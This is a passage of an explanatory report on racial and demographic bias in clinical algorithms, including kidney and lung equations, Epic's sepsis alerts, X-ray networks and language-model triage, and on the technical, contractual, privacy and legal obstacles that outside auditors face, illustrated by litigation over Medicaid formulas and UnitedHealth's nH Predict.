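Lung-function tests had a similar adjustment. A patient blows into a machine called a spirometer, which compares the volume of air with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. For Black patients, the software lowered the expected amount. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expected volume is 4 litres and a patient manages 3. The result is 75%, which a clinic might treat as abnormal if its cut-off is 80%. If the software first lowers the expected volume by 12%, to 3.52 litres, the same breath gives a result of 85% and the patient appears healthy.

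The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that this adjustment made it harder for Black patients to get on the transplant list. Temple Health, one of a group of Philadelphia health systems that dropped it, expects to diagnose lung disease earlier in Black and Asian patients. A lower score could also count against a patient, for instance if a surgeon decides the lungs are too weak for an operation.

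Not every race term reduced care for Black patients. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* describes a heart disease calculator that gave Black patients a higher risk than other patients with the same test results, which led to more statin prescriptions. If race were removed from that calculator, fewer Black patients would be offered statins, which would be an improvement only if the original risks were too high. The index that rates donated kidneys had a race term that made organs from Black donors look less suitable. The OPTN refitted that index in October 2024 without race or hepatitis C.

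For The Record describes a study that identified 48 calculators with a race term, only seven of which had been revised to remove it. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) finds that a growing number of specialties and institutions are dropping these terms.

### Who could act on a published formula

Because the kidney equation was public, critics could point to the exact number they objected to and calculate what would happen without it. Hospitals could also recalculate old results using only creatinine, age and sex. Correcting waiting times would have been far harder if the estimates had come from a model like Epic's second sepsis score, because each hospital would have needed its own old version of the model and every input it had used.

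But no one could tell whether the multiplier was right just by reading it. Checking it took measured GFR from Black and non-Black patients, much as finding the bias in Impact Pro took data on patients' later health. Doctors also had little reason to question a number that seemed to have good science behind it. David Jones, a Harvard professor who studies the culture of medicine, told The Markup that many race adjustments were "well-intentioned" attempts to do well by Black patients, but that people hadn't looked carefully enough at how the tools worked in practice.

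Once critics had made their case, change depended on organisations that could impose it. The task force could only recommend the new equation, and *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted it unevenly. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and pharmacy organisations were still urging hospitals to use race-free estimates when deciding on medication. The OPTN, by contrast, could make its rule compulsory because it controls the waiting list.

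Patients are now asking the courts to decide who was responsible for the old estimates. In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia let a Black veteran proceed with a civil rights suit against the United Network for Organ Sharing, which has run the transplant waiting list, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*. In a separate proposed class action, the organisation argues that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate kidney function. If that defence succeeds, the organisation will not have to answer for the formula used to determine which patients met the threshold it set.

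Checking how an equation affects each racial group requires data on race, even if the equation doesn't use race. Khazanchi and colleagues warn that recent efforts to stop collecting this data in the national kidney disease registry would make inequities in transplants harder to monitor, Lapid reported for Reuters.

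## How is bias found in clinical models that nobody can read?

Anyone who read the old kidney equation could see its race multiplier. A neural network that reads chest X-rays has millions of parameters, none of which stands for race, so an auditor has to judge from its results whether it works worse for some patients. The auditor can test the model at a new hospital, compare its errors across groups of patients, or see whether its answer changes when only a patient's stated identity does. Such tests have exposed serious faults in sepsis alerts, X-ray models and language models. Repairing the models has been harder, and a repair that works at one hospital can fail at another.

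### How the tests work

In an external validation, researchers test a model on patients from a hospital not involved in its development. They collect its scores for every patient over several months, preferably while the software runs silently, so that the scores can't influence treatment. They work out from the records who fell ill and when, discard any scores produced after a patient fell ill, and calculate measures such as AUROC and sensitivity. The result depends on how they define the illness and which scores they count.

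A subgroup audit uses the same data but calculates error rates separately by age, sex, race or insurance, and sometimes for combinations such as Black women. Researchers have to decide which error would do the most harm. For a tool that sets the order in which a radiologist reads X-rays, the most harmful error is labeling an ill patient healthy, because that patient then waits longest.

A counterfactual test needs no patient outcomes. The researchers write a case description, make copies that differ only in a phrase such as "homeless" or "high-income", and put every copy to the model. For a yes-or-no recommendation,

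effect of a label = share of cases with a yes when the label is present − share with a yes when it is absent.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so researchers need many cases or repeated runs to separate the effect of changing the label from chance. The test also works only on models that take the label as an input, so it can't be used on ones like the care-management score, which didn't use race.

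### Epic's sepsis alerts

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model had a simple formula, but it was a black box because the formula was secret. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUROC of 0.63, based on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 of the university's patients. With the alert cut-off at 6, the model caught 843 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis. It also flagged 6,128 stays without sepsis.

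In 660 of the 843 cases that the model caught, doctors gave antibiotics promptly anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183 patients, or one in every 38 the model flagged.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap between the two AUROC figures to how Epic labelled sepsis. Epic trained the model on cases billed as sepsis and dated onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and it couldn't learn from cases they missed.

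In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports that Epic disputed the study, saying the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model and had picked a low cut-off suited to a team that wants to check many patients. Epic also counted the 183 patients as a benefit. TechTarget quotes Epic as saying that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs.

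The point about the cut-off answers only the complaint about false alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, and a higher cut-off would have missed even more cases than the two thirds already missed. The formula was available to customers, so staff at hundreds of hospitals could have read that antibiotic orders were among the inputs. But the weakness became widely known only after outsiders compared the scores with what happened to patients.

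*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the model depended on doctors' suspicions, using 77,582 stays at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge included, but 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, once the study also excluded scores from after clinicians had started to respond by ordering antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Some of this drop may reflect how little is known about a patient early in a stay, but that is when an alert would be most useful.

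The model's performance also varied between hospitals. In a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The University of Michigan summarises the study in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, the current international consensus. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. The second version did better at all four health systems, and the share of flagged patients who had sepsis rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. It still performed well when they counted only scores from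 before clinicians' first orders, so it does more than reflect what doctors already suspect.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local training. The model ran silently during 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they used one score per stay, but 0.62 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

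| Tested at | Version | Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | First | Epic's own method | 0.76–0.83 |
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | First | Before sepsis | 0.63 |
| Michigan, 2018–2020 | First | Before sepsis | 0.62 |
| Michigan, 2018–2020 | First | Before sepsis and before treatment | 0.47 |
| Four health systems | First | Before sepsis | 0.65–0.84 |
| Four health systems | Second, locally trained | Before sepsis | 0.82–0.92 |
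| Four health systems | Second, locally trained | Before sepsis and before clinicians' first orders | 0.80–0.90 |
| Tufts | Second, not locally trained | One per stay | 0.86 |
| Tufts | Second, not locally trained | Every score | 0.62 |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that using one score per stay makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, ignoring earlier false alarms. For other patients, they took the highest score of the whole stay. But these patients had far less time to trigger an alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis. This method gave six false alerts for every true one, while counting every score gave 24.

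Hospitals often cope with large numbers of alerts by muting further ones for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. If a patient had a false alarm and then developed sepsis, the mute could block the correct alert.

### Which patients the models miss

At Tufts the sepsis model made very different errors in young and old patients, as these figures for a cut-off of 25 show.

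| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 7,647 | 16,485 | 7,808 |
| Stays with sepsis | 54 | 445 | 550 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 65% | 41% | 33% |
| Other stays falsely flagged | 1% | 9% | 32% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The model missed sepsis cases in the youngest group at nearly twice the rate it did in the oldest, yet its AUROC was much higher for the youngest group. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients within a group, but the alert uses the same cut-off score of 25 for everyone. Young people seldom get sepsis, so they tend to have low scores, and many who do get it never reach the cut-off. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. But they compared the groups' AUROCs and typical scores, not the share of cases missed, so they could have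 overlooked a gap like this one.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked for missed disease in neural networks that read X-rays. They trained networks on 707,626 images from three public collections, gathered at hospitals in Massachusetts, California and Maryland. When a network saw no disease, it returned the label "no finding". For each group they calculated

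underdiagnosis rate = ill patients labelled "no finding" / all ill patients.

In the Massachusetts collection, the only one with data on race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. In the Maryland collection, the rate was highest among men and people over 80. That collection came from a research hospital that admits only patients with an illness under study there, and its rate for people over 80 was estimated from just 37 images.

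The networks also raised fewer false alarms in the groups they underdiagnosed. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reason that if the networks were simply bad at reading these patients' X-rays, they would miss more disease and also raise more false alarms, so they must be selectively labeling these patients healthy. The researchers suspect the networks amplified doctors' tendency to underdiagnose the same groups.

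Differences in how common a disease is can explain at least part of the pattern. The sepsis model also missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms among the young, probably because sepsis is rarer in that group. Using one cut-off for everyone can produce the same pattern in X-ray models when illness is less common in one group, even if doctors diagnosed everyone equally well. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider the gap unfair whatever its cause, since ill patients in the group still wait longer for care. The cause does affect the remedy, because a new cut-off can address a difference in how common the disease is but can't correct biased diagnoses in the training data.

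Newer models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that, in a model that learned from X-rays and text together, underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

### Race in the image

An X-ray model can infer a patient's race even when race is left out of its inputs. Judy Gichoya, Imon Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan, including chest CT. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* recounts that the networks did this easily, even on outside data, and that differences in age or tissue density didn't explain how. The signal was present in every region of the image, and it remained even when the researchers degraded images so badly that experts could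 no longer recognise them as medical scans. A radiologist therefore can't tell by looking at a scan whether a model is using race, and an auditor can't edit race out of the scan for a counterfactual test.

A network could encode a patient's age, sex or race without using it to diagnose disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the two are related by training 3,456 networks on X-rays from Massachusetts. They froze each network's internal layers and trained a simple classifier to guess the patient's age group, sex or race from the values inside. Networks that allowed more accurate guesses also had larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age with the label "no finding" and 0.71 for race with fluid around the lungs. Some gaps between age groups reached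 30 percentage points.

These correlations suggest that the networks use demographic features as shortcuts, much as the COVID-19 models used text markers on the films, but they don't prove that any particular network does. The test also requires access to a model's internals, which outside auditors seldom have.

### The same case with a different patient

Language models are easier to test for this kind of bias because a researcher can change the words that describe a patient's identity. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes how Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case had 32 versions with different patient backgrounds but identical clinical details, and the models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

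*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that all nine models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. For LGBTQIA+ patients, recommendations for a mental health assessment increased roughly six- to sevenfold.

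Biased models can therefore recommend too much care as well as too little. An unnecessary procedure can injure a patient, and an unneeded psychiatric assessment can distract doctors from the illness that brought the patient in. Some differences in recommendations might be defensible, for example because a homeless patient may have nowhere safe to recover, but neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the ones the researchers found.

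In *New Model, Old Risks?*, the same team (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5, which OpenAI released that year. They used 500 cases, the same number of labels as before, and a version of each case with no label. GPT-5 was no better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and seemed worse on several measures. It recommended mental health screening for several LGBTQIA+ groups in 100% of cases, compared with 41% to 73% for comparable groups with GPT-4o. It also rated several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing for them.

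Other audits have more mixed results, especially on race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), itself a counterfactual audit of six model families, reviews several tests of emergency triage. In one, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on which of five commercial models was used. Another compared the changed decisions with real patients' outcomes. Mentioning a psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but mentioning race, language or insurance did not. The second test is more informative because it checks whether the changed decisions were worse.

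On this evidence, better models have not reliably removed the bias. But nobody seems to have published a repeat of Omar's test on a model released in 2026, so it is unclear whether the newest models are still biased.

### What corrections achieve and what they cost

Developers can try to correct a model during training. Reweighting makes the network pay more attention to groups that it would otherwise serve badly, either by showing it their images more often or by giving extra weight to whichever group has the highest error. Adversarial training goes further and tries to remove information about the group. A second network tries to guess the patient's group from the first network's internal values, and the first network learns to minimise

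error in diagnosing disease − λ × second network's error in guessing the group,

where λ sets how much the developer cares about hiding the group. The first network does best when it diagnoses accurately and leaves the second one guessing.

These methods worked well on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. Yang and colleagues found that, without correction, the share of enlarged hearts a network missed differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Adversarial training and one form of reweighting closed this gap with little change in AUROC. Showing the network more images from small groups helped only in some cases.

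The corrections also had drawbacks. Networks with smaller gaps between groups in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration, so their stated risks became less accurate for some groups than for others. For certain findings, a larger share of their positive results was also wrong.

The benefit often disappeared at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on five outside collections. In five of the 16 combinations of finding and patient group they examined, the networks that were fairest on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data. In three more, fairness on the original data was only weakly linked to fairness on the new data. For example, a network trained in California to recognise healthy X-rays performed almost equally well for men and women there. On the Massachusetts X-rays, it wrongly classified ill women as healthy 3.2 percentage points more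 often than ill men. Its performance had fallen for both sexes, but much more for women.

Based on these results, developers who can't get data from the new hospital would do better to choose the network whose internal values contain the least information about a patient's group than the one with the smallest gap in errors between groups. On average, adversarial training produced the fairest results on outside data. A hospital would still have to check the model on its own patients, because an average over many settings doesn't guarantee a fair result in any one of them.

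Changing the cut-off for one group takes less work than retraining the model. Tufts could catch more sepsis in young patients by lowering the cut-off for them below 25, but this would also cause more false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues agree that separate cut-offs can easily equalise underdiagnosis, but they point out serious difficulties. The hospital must know every patient's group, and the number of cut-offs multiplies when groups are combined. The Massachusetts data have two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three types of insurance, which makes 180 combinations, many with too few ill patients to set a cut-off reliably.

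Equalising both missed cases and false alarms between groups may be impossible without doing harm. If a model is worse at ranking patients in one group at every cut-off, the only way to match both error rates is to deliberately make it worse for the other group, for instance by changing some of its answers at random. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that this would be ethical.

Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks to match how often each group falls ill. It doesn't change how the model ranks patients within a group, so it can't make the model better at telling ill patients from healthy ones. It can also conflict with the goal of equal error rates, as Yang and colleagues' results show. None of these studies measured how recalibration alone would affect patients.

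The measured improvement in Epic's model came from replacing it. The four health systems adopted the new version's label, more complex method and local training all at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Tuttle and colleagues cite another test in which a locally trained version had an AUROC of 0.84 when the researchers counted every score, far above the 0.62 at Tufts. The patients were different, so only part of that gain may come from the training. Each local version also needs its own audit.

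STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the first version sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or some hospitals turned them off. Turning the model off ends the false alarms at once, but it also gives up whatever good the model was doing. In ten months at Michigan, the model flagged 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, so the most the hospital could have lost by turning it off was earlier treatment for those patients. Neither study of the first version at Michigan measured whether alerts changed how many patients died.

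Users of a language model usually can't retrain it, so they rely on instructions to reduce bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that this and other methods "showed promise". With a prompt that Omar and colleagues tested, GPT-5 accepted an invented medical detail in 8% of runs, down from 65%, but accepting false details is a different fault from bias.

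### Patients an outcome audit can't see

An audit can establish little about a small group, as the sepsis results at Tufts show. The model caught 59.7% of cases in Black patients and 63.1% in white patients, and Tuttle and colleagues describe its performance as similar across races. But only 77 of the Black patients' stays involved sepsis, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 15 points against them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues excluded subgroups with 15 or fewer members. Native American patients accounted for only 0.29% of the X-rays with a recorded race, so almost none of their subgroups by age or insurance could be tested.

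Records often don't include a patient's race. Four of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used had no data on it. In the Massachusetts collection, the hospital had recorded race and insurance only for people who went into intensive care at some point, so about 100,000 X-rays lacked both. The findings on race therefore come from unusually sick patients, and the networks may behave differently on people who went home from the emergency department.

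The recorded outcomes may be biased too. Software produced the disease labels for the X-rays by reading radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. If radiologists had overlooked disease in some patients, the labels would repeat their mistakes. The same problem arises when researchers grade language models against past decisions. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* notes that one of its sets of emergency cases relies on priorities that nurses assigned on the spot, which may contain errors.

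A sepsis alert can make itself appear correct, because if it prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the measured accuracy of Epic's second version, though sepsis was no more common after that version was introduced than before.

The audit also had to exclude patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If staff take longer to draw blood from some groups than from others, the audit will miss more of those groups' cases.

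## What keeps outsiders from examining health algorithms?

The researchers who audited Epic's sepsis model worked at hospitals that ran it, so they had both the scores and the patients' records. Patients, journalists and most academics don't have that access. The owner of an algorithm can refuse to disclose it as a trade secret, and the owner's contracts may bar customers from testing it or publishing what they find. Privacy law restricts access to the records needed for an outcome audit. By the time an outsider has overcome these obstacles, the owner may have changed the software. Courts have forced some owners to disclose more, but usually only after patients had lost care.

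### Trade secrets and contracts

US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner doesn't have to register the secret or prove in advance that it qualifies. The owner can refuse a request for an algorithm's formula, and the person who asked must challenge the refusal in court. A patent, by contrast, would require the owner to publish how the invention works.

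Software can stay secret even when a public programme buys it. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that business information is confidential if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial harm.

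Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product operates by studying a legally obtained copy, but software licences often ban it. Some licences also forbid customers to publish performance tests without the supplier's consent, so a hospital could discover that an alert misses young patients and be unable to warn other hospitals. Federal rules now limit gag clauses in contracts for certified health record software. If a model runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can also close the account of anyone who sends it thousands of test cases.

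Such terms don't always prevent criticism. The Michigan researchers published their findings on Epic's model while their hospital was a customer, and the team that studied the care-management score had signed no confidentiality agreement. But both teams got access through a hospital that used the product, which a patient can't do when an insurer runs the algorithm on its own computers.

### Why developers want secrecy

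A rival that had a model's weights could sell the same product without paying for the data and training. Even output-only access can give a simple model away. In a logistic regression, the risk p that the model returns satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ.

A simple risk formula with 20 inputs has 21 unknown weights, one for each input plus an intercept, and each query gives one equation. If the model returns exact risks, someone who can choose the inputs can recover the formula from 21 well-chosen queries. Secrecy therefore does little to stop a competitor who can query a simple score, though it still keeps the formula from a patient who can't. Copying a neural network takes far more queries, and the copy is usually only approximate.

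Insurers and public programmes also worry about gaming. If doctors know which phrase gets a request approved, some will write it whether or not it is true. This concern is serious when software screens the doctor's own words for fraud, but weaker when the inputs are hard to fake. Anyone could read the kidney equation, for example, yet few people could adjust a patient's creatinine level to suit it. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest doctors to send the right documents, because they need to know the criteria to do so.

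The security argument is that people could misuse a model. Someone with the weights of an image classifier can search efficiently for tiny changes to a scan that would reverse the diagnosis. Neural networks can also memorise parts of their training data, so publishing the weights of a model trained on hospital notes might expose patients. These risks are good reasons to control who gets access and what they may copy, but not to turn away every independent examiner.

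### Patient records

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, makes audits much easier for a hospital than for an outsider. A hospital can use its own records to check the quality of care without patients' permission, and can share them with a firm it hires for that purpose. But the hospital chooses the firm and can decide whether anyone else sees the results. An outside researcher generally needs the patients' permission, a waiver from a review board, or records without identifying details.

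HIPAA's standard method of de-identifying patient records removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most of the postcode and every date except the year. An auditor then can't tell whether a sepsis alert came before or after the first antibiotics, unless the hospital replaces the dates with hours since admission. HIPAA also allows a "limited data set", which can keep dates and full postcodes if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact patients. Both versions can include race, but in a small group, race combined with age and a rare disease may identify one person. A cautious hospital may therefore withhold the records most needed for a subgroup audit.

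Insurers' algorithms are particularly hard to audit by patient outcomes. An insurer has bills for the care it paid for, but if it refuses to pay for a nursing facility and the patient goes home, the only evidence of what happened next may be in a doctor's notes. To link those notes to the refusal, an auditor needs cooperation from both the insurer and the organisation that holds the notes, and enough identifying detail to match the records.

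### When the software changes

An audit describes only the version of the software the auditor tested. In January 2026, Medicare began a pilot called WISeR, in which technology companies use AI to review requests for treatment. According to KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026), executives at some of those companies said they were still adding features in the spring. An audit of January's decisions might reveal little about the software in use by June.

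To re-examine a past decision, an auditor needs the version of the software in use at the time, the data that went into it, and a log that connects the two. A hospital can archive software that runs on its own computers, but it can't archive a language model that runs on a supplier's servers, and the supplier may update or withdraw the model at any time.

### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can see only a model's outputs will miss too much, partly because nobody can test every input. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in 100,000, an auditor who asks 10,000 random questions has about a 90% chance of missing it. An auditor with access to the model's weights can use gradients to search for inputs that cause a failure, which is far more efficient than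 guessing.

Output tests also examine the entire product at once. If a filter blocks a chatbot's dangerous advice about doses, the auditor can't tell that the underlying model is unsafe. Explanations based only on outputs are unreliable, as when LIME and SHAP gave misleading explanations of the disguised models. An auditor who finds a fault from outputs alone often can't tell the developer what caused it. Casper, Bucknall and colleagues therefore want auditors to have the model's weights and documents about how the developer built and tested the system.

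Their argument is strongest for language models, which accept an unlimited range of questions. Access to internals revealed the race-related feature in the language model Gemma-2, for example. The argument is weaker for a risk score with a few dozen inputs. Auditors found the faults in Epic's first sepsis model and in the care-management score from outcome data, without needing the weights.

The paper also proposes ways to give auditors deeper access without handing over the model. A developer can build an interface that lets auditors compute gradients or retrain the model on the developer's servers, but not download the weights. Auditors can also work on site, using the company's machines, as inspectors do in other industries, and contracts can forbid them to leak what they see. These arrangements address most of the risk of copying, though the developer may be able to watch what the auditor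 tests. Confidentiality agreements should protect the code but leave auditors free to publish the faults they find, because an agreement that also covered the findings would bring back the gag clause.

Patient data can stay where it is too, if developers bring their algorithms to the data, as Dandelion planned to let them do.

### The Medicaid cases in Idaho and Arkansas

A judge can order a company or government to disclose a secret to the other side in a lawsuit and forbid that side to share it further. *K.W. v. Armstrong* shows what disclosure can achieve. The ACLU of Idaho brought the case in 2012 on behalf of people whose disability budgets the state had cut. The plaintiffs' experts obtained the budget formula and the data behind it, and found that the state had discarded about two thirds of its records because of errors and gaps, then fitted the formula to the rest. According to the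 ACLU, the formula failed basic statistical tests.

In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that the budget method was so unreliable that it violated due process, the constitutional guarantee that a government won't take away a benefit without a fair procedure. The state later agreed in a settlement to develop a new method. The spreadsheet was simple enough for anyone to read, but its weights would not have shown how many records the state had discarded, so the case also depended on the data.

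In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid received. In 2016 the state replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Many people lost hours, and several sued with the help of Legal Aid of Arkansas. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A trial judge struck down the rule in 2018 because the agency had not properly notified the public.

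EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), filed in a later dispute over Medicare, cites *Ledgerwood* as an example of algorithms cutting benefits without warning or explanation. The Arkansas litigation also exposed plain mistakes. The Verge reported in 2018 that a software company had used a version of the algorithm that didn't account for diabetes problems, and that faulty coding of cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours. Even a correct description of the method would not have revealed these mistakes, because they were in the software that carried it out. Finding such errors requires access to the code, or at least a way to run test cases and compare the results with the written rules.

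### The suit over nH Predict

Due process binds governments, not private companies, so the families suing UnitedHealth rely on their insurance contracts. They allege that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to cut off payment for care after a hospital stay, even though the plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make such decisions.

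In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The contract claims survived because the court can judge them by comparing what the company did with what it promised in writing. The court will therefore decide who or what refused the care, but not whether the patients needed it, so neither outcome would show how accurate the tool was.

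UnitedHealth Group argues in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that its subsidiary naviHealth uses nH Predict to estimate, from similar past patients, how long someone will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much they will recover and what help they will need afterwards. By its account, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. The company adds that coordinators haven't used nH Predict for prior authorization since May 2023, six months before the suit.

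Even on this account, the tool has some influence on coverage, because coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies for the facility. A short estimate could lead to an earlier review, and possibly an earlier denial, even if a physician makes the final decision. Only internal documents and testimony can show how much weight coordinators and physicians gave the estimate.

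The company objected that much of what the families asked for was irrelevant or too burdensome. It also argued that documents from before July 2019, when it began using naviHealth's services, would contain the health information of other insurers' patients. On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted part of the families' request and gave the company 21 days to comply (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

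| UnitedHealth had to produce | It did not have to produce |
|---|---|
| All documents and messages that discuss or analyse nH Predict | Documents on compliance with accepted medical standards |
| Documents on how the tool works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017 | Policies for types of hospital where the company does not use the tool |
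| Projected savings on care after a hospital stay | General figures on revenue and profit |
| Documents on government investigations of AI in these claims | Documents on internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline records of care coordinators and medical directors | Discipline records of all other naviHealth staff |

The company also had to name the people who developed the tool and hand over its internal AI Review Board's documents about the tool. For 300 members of the proposed class, it had to identify the staff involved in deciding to end coverage.

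Elkins left out the source code because she was not persuaded that it mattered to the contract claims, and trade secrecy played no part in her reasoning. The families' lawyers could therefore learn what managers hoped the tool would do and how they rewarded staff for using it, but could not test its predictions. Of the material the lawyers receive, the public sees only what they file openly or present at a trial.

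Elkins allowed requests going back to 2017 because a change in the company's practices could be evidence. She cited a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a reason to investigate, but the company began using naviHealth's reviewers and its software at the same time, so the increase can't show which caused it.

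The case has moved slowly since then. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for evidence and for deciding whether the suit can proceed as a class action. UnitedHealth then asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The families objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. At a hearing on 1 September, Elkins allowed the new defence and gave the families until 14 October to disclose expert evidence, according to the minutes of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026).

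### Why 90% is not the error rate

In September 2026 social media posts claimed that UnitedHealth was denying care with an AI that had a 90% error rate, as Potter recounts. The figure is really the success rate that the families allege for appeals. They also allege that more than 80% of prior-authorization denials were reversed, Zachary notes. To get the error rate for all denials, one would need

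error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u,

where a is the share of denials that patients appeal, r is the share of those appeals that succeed, and u is the share of the remaining denials that were wrong. The original complaint alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On these figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. If all the other denials were right, the error rate would be 0.18%. If they were all wrong, it would be 99.98%. The appeals can't narrow that range, because they provide no direct information about u.

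A successful appeal doesn't prove the algorithm was wrong, because a physician may have made the original decision or the patient may have sent new documents. The low number of appeals isn't evidence that patients accepted the denials, since many of them were old and ill and had only days to appeal.

A better test would be to have independent doctors review a random sample of all denials, without knowing the original decision, and judge whether each patient qualified. With 400 cases, the result would usually be within about five percentage points of the true rate. UnitedHealth has offered the families a sample of the proposed class's administrative records. Those records might be enough for this test if the sample is random and they contain sufficient medical detail, although the contract claims don't require such a test.

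### What public records revealed about WISeR

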